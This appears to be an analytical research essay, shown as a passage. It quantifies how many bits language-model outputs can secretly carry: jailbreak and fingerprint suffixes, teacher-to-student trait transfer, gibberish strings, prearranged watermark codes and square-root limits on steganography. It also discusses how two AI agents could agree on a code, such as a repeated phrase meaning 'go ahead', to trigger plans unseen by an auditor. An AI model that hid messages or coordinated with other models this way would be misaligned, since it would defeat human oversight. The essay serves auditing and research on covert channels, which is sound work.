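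The figure of 1.38 bits probably overstates how much the text conveyed, because the formula assumes that DeepSeek could only guess at random without it. Suppose DeepSeek could answer half of the questions correctly without the text. If it gave the right answer a probability of 50% on every question, the text supplied about 1.17 bits per question. It could also score 50% by giving the right answer a probability of 100% on a third of the questions and guessing at random on the rest. The text would then supply nothing on that third, and the average would fall to about 0.78 bits. Pei and colleagues' theorem accounts for this by starting from the uncertainty that remains once the model has been given the question, instead of from log₂ *N*.

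In another respect the figure is too low, because it covers only one question and a document can answer many. If the compressed document had 1,000 tokens, one question would demonstrate about 0.001 bits per token, and 20 unrelated questions answered with the same accuracy would demonstrate 20 times as much.

### Suffixes, favourite animals and random strings

A suffix that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse can convey at most one bit through the model's behaviour, because the model either complies or refuses. The published success rates imply much less. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 complied with 34.3% of requests when one of the suffixes was added and 1.8% when it wasn't. If a sender added that suffix for one message and left it off for the other, with equal odds, someone who saw only whether GPT-3.5 complied would learn about 0.15 bits per request. Claude 2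 refused every request with or without the suffix, so they would learn zero bits from its behaviour.

The fingerprint suffixes, each of which makes a chosen model answer with a particular number, can convey much more. With four-digit numbers and the 95.2% accuracy reported for Llama-2-7B, one suffix conveys about 12.4 bits if every number works equally well. Models that weren't used in the search gave the chosen number at most about 1% of the time, so a suffix conveyed no more than about 0.05 bits to them.

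A teacher model's favourite animal takes only a few bits to specify, while the training set that passes it to a student is very long. If the teacher could have any of 30 favourites, the student can learn at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits about which one it has. One replication trained its students on 10,000 lists of numbers. If each list had only 20 tokens, the training set had 200,000 tokens, so the trait accounts for at most one bit per 40,000 tokens.

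Most students learn less than the full 4.9 bits. In the study of 30 traits, the student's preference rose most for the teacher's trait in 24.7% of cases, which gives 0.44 bits for the whole training set. The real figure is higher, because the wrong answers clustered around related traits.

The classifier told a biased teacher's list from a control list 53% of the time, which works out to about 0.0026 bits per pair. It would need at least 385 pairs to gain one bit, even if every pair added new information.

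| Case | Possible messages | Accuracy | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a compressed document | 4 | 90.19% | 1.38 bits per question |
| Fingerprint suffix, on the model it was made for | 10,000 | 95.2% | 12.4 bits per suffix |
| Fingerprint suffix, on other models | 10,000 | about 1% or less | at most 0.05 bits per suffix |
| Teacher's favourite, from the student's largest gain | 30 | 24.7% | 0.44 bits per training set |
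| Output unrelated to the message | *N* | 1/*N* | 0 |

The last row covers random output, such as R1's gibberish from a faulty server. A receiver can only guess, so the formula gives exactly zero for any number of messages.

Output that changes from one attempt to the next conveys little more information. Suppose a model tries to signal one of four messages in gibberish, but its strings vary so much that a receiver is right 30% of the time instead of the 25% expected by chance. Each string then conveys about 0.009 bits, so the sender would need more than 100 strings to convey one bit, and the weak link between messages and strings would have to stay the same throughout. Gligor requires measurements of a channel's rate to be repeatable, and the same rule would exclude most of the striking one-off examples of models' "secret words".

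Output that looks random may still carry a message. Gligor notes that an auditor generally can't tell from the records what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it, and can't distinguish information from noise by inspection alone. An estimate of zero therefore applies only to the receiver tested, since another receiver with the key might recover everything.

### What a deliberate code can achieve

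Much higher rates are possible when someone designs a code and gives it to both sides. *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) studies how to hide a message, such as the source of a text, without noticeably changing how likely a model is to write each token.

In their simplest example, the model always has two equally likely candidates for the next token. The sender and receiver divide the vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1. About half the time, the two candidates fall in different halves and the sender can choose the bit. Otherwise, both candidates stand for the same bit, so the bit is fixed. If the sender can see the candidates for many positions in advance, it can arrange its code around the fixed bits, and the receiver doesn't need to know where they are. With a large vocabulary, the rate approaches 0.5 bits per token.

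Guo and colleagues also simulated a more realistic version on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in blocks of text instead of writing strictly from left to right, which lets the sender look ahead. They hid 6 bits in two blocks of eight tokens, or 0.375 bits per token, and the receiver got fewer than 10% of the bits wrong. If the errors were independent, the redundancy needed to correct a 10% error rate would reduce this to about 0.2 bits per token, or one bit every five tokens, compared with at most one per 40,000 for the favourite animal.

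These rates depend on a prearranged code, so there is no reason to expect a model that degenerates by itself to come near them. The sender and receiver share a secret key as long as the message, and the receiver already knows how the code relates to the model's token probabilities. Guo and colleagues also raised the temperature to give the sender more choices. Their method can't handle long blocks because the calculations grow too quickly.

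### Why longer texts may hide less per token

In practice, many hiding methods follow a square-root law. At a given risk of detection, the number of bits a sender can hide grows with the square root of the text's length rather than in proportion to its length. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives an example in which the cover, the innocent-looking material that holds the message, becomes four times as long. The sender can then hide only twice as many bits, so the number of bits per element of the cover halves.

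Suppose the sender alters a small share ε of the *n* tokens in a text. The payload grows in proportion to *n*ε, but the auditor's statistical evidence grows in proportion to *n*ε². To keep the evidence constant as the text gets longer, the sender has to keep ε proportional to 1/√*n*, so the payload grows only with √*n*, which is the square-root law. If a sender can safely hide 100 bits in 10,000 tokens, it can hide about 1,000 bits in a million tokens, rather than the 10,000 that proportional growth would allow.

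The exact form of the square root law varies. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender can hide about √*n* log *n* bits by altering about √*n* symbols. This is somewhat more than √*n* bits because no noise corrupts the text on its way to the receiver. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested the law using four detection methods and a range of payload and cover sizes, and the results followed it closely.

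However, the law assumes an imperfect hiding method. With a method that is perfectly secure by Cachin's criterion, the payload can grow in proportion to length. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that such methods are unlikely for complicated covers such as digital media, because neither the sender nor the auditor knows the exact probabilities of ordinary covers. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, considers the law a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) is more sceptical, pointing out that the law's proofs rely on fairly restrictive assumptions and that other reasonable models allow proportional growth. It sees the disagreement as largely about which hiding methods count as realistic.

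Language models make that question harder, because a program that runs an open model can read the exact probability of every token. If the program also controls which token it picks, it can hide a message almost perfectly, and the square-root law may offer little protection. A model that writes in the ordinary way has less control, because the sampler picks each token at random and the model can signal only by shifting the probabilities. An auditor with a clean copy of the model could compare the two models and would gain evidence as the text grew longer. The law is therefore probably a better guide to what a model could hide by itself than to what a person could hide with the model's help.

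### When a few bits are enough

A low rate isn't always safe, since capacity describes long messages and a dangerous message may be short. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a channel that takes 1 unit of time to send the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate falls towards zero as the message grows, but it still delivers the first four bits without error in 15 units of time.

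A proposed "small message criterion" supplements capacity. Under it, the people responsible for a system decide how long a leaked message they can tolerate, how quickly it may arrive and how accurately. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sustained leak would compromise.

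One bit is enough to start a plan that the receiver already has. If two agents have agreed that a certain repeated phrase means "go ahead", the phrase doesn't need to describe the plan. Ten such phrases would let the sender choose among ten plans. An auditor would therefore have reason to worry about even an average of 0.001 bits per token, because 1,000 tokens at that rate could carry one bit.

The evidence on degenerate text doesn't show that a sender and receiver have agreed on a code. Gligor points out that the rate a channel can reach depends on the code they have agreed on. Guo and colleagues give the two sides a key and a description of the code, and Pei and colleagues' models share their notations through written rules. A string that affects two models in the same way doesn't provide such an agreement, and neither does a habit of writing odd words, unless a receiver has some way to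 learn what the sender means by them.

Two models could agree on a code by discussing it openly, as the agents in the alien game did. A person could also give both models the same codebook, or a developer could train them on text that contains one. Two copies of the same model might choose the same code without any contact, because each would choose in the same way.

Researchers could test this last possibility by asking one copy to express one of eight messages in gibberish and another copy, with no shared instructions about the code, to identify it. Guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so accuracy at that level would mean the strings conveyed nothing. Accuracy of 50% would mean each string conveyed about 0.6 bits. A different model should read the same strings as a control. If it did equally well, the copies would be relying on clues that other models can also read, and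 an auditor could use such a model to read the messages.
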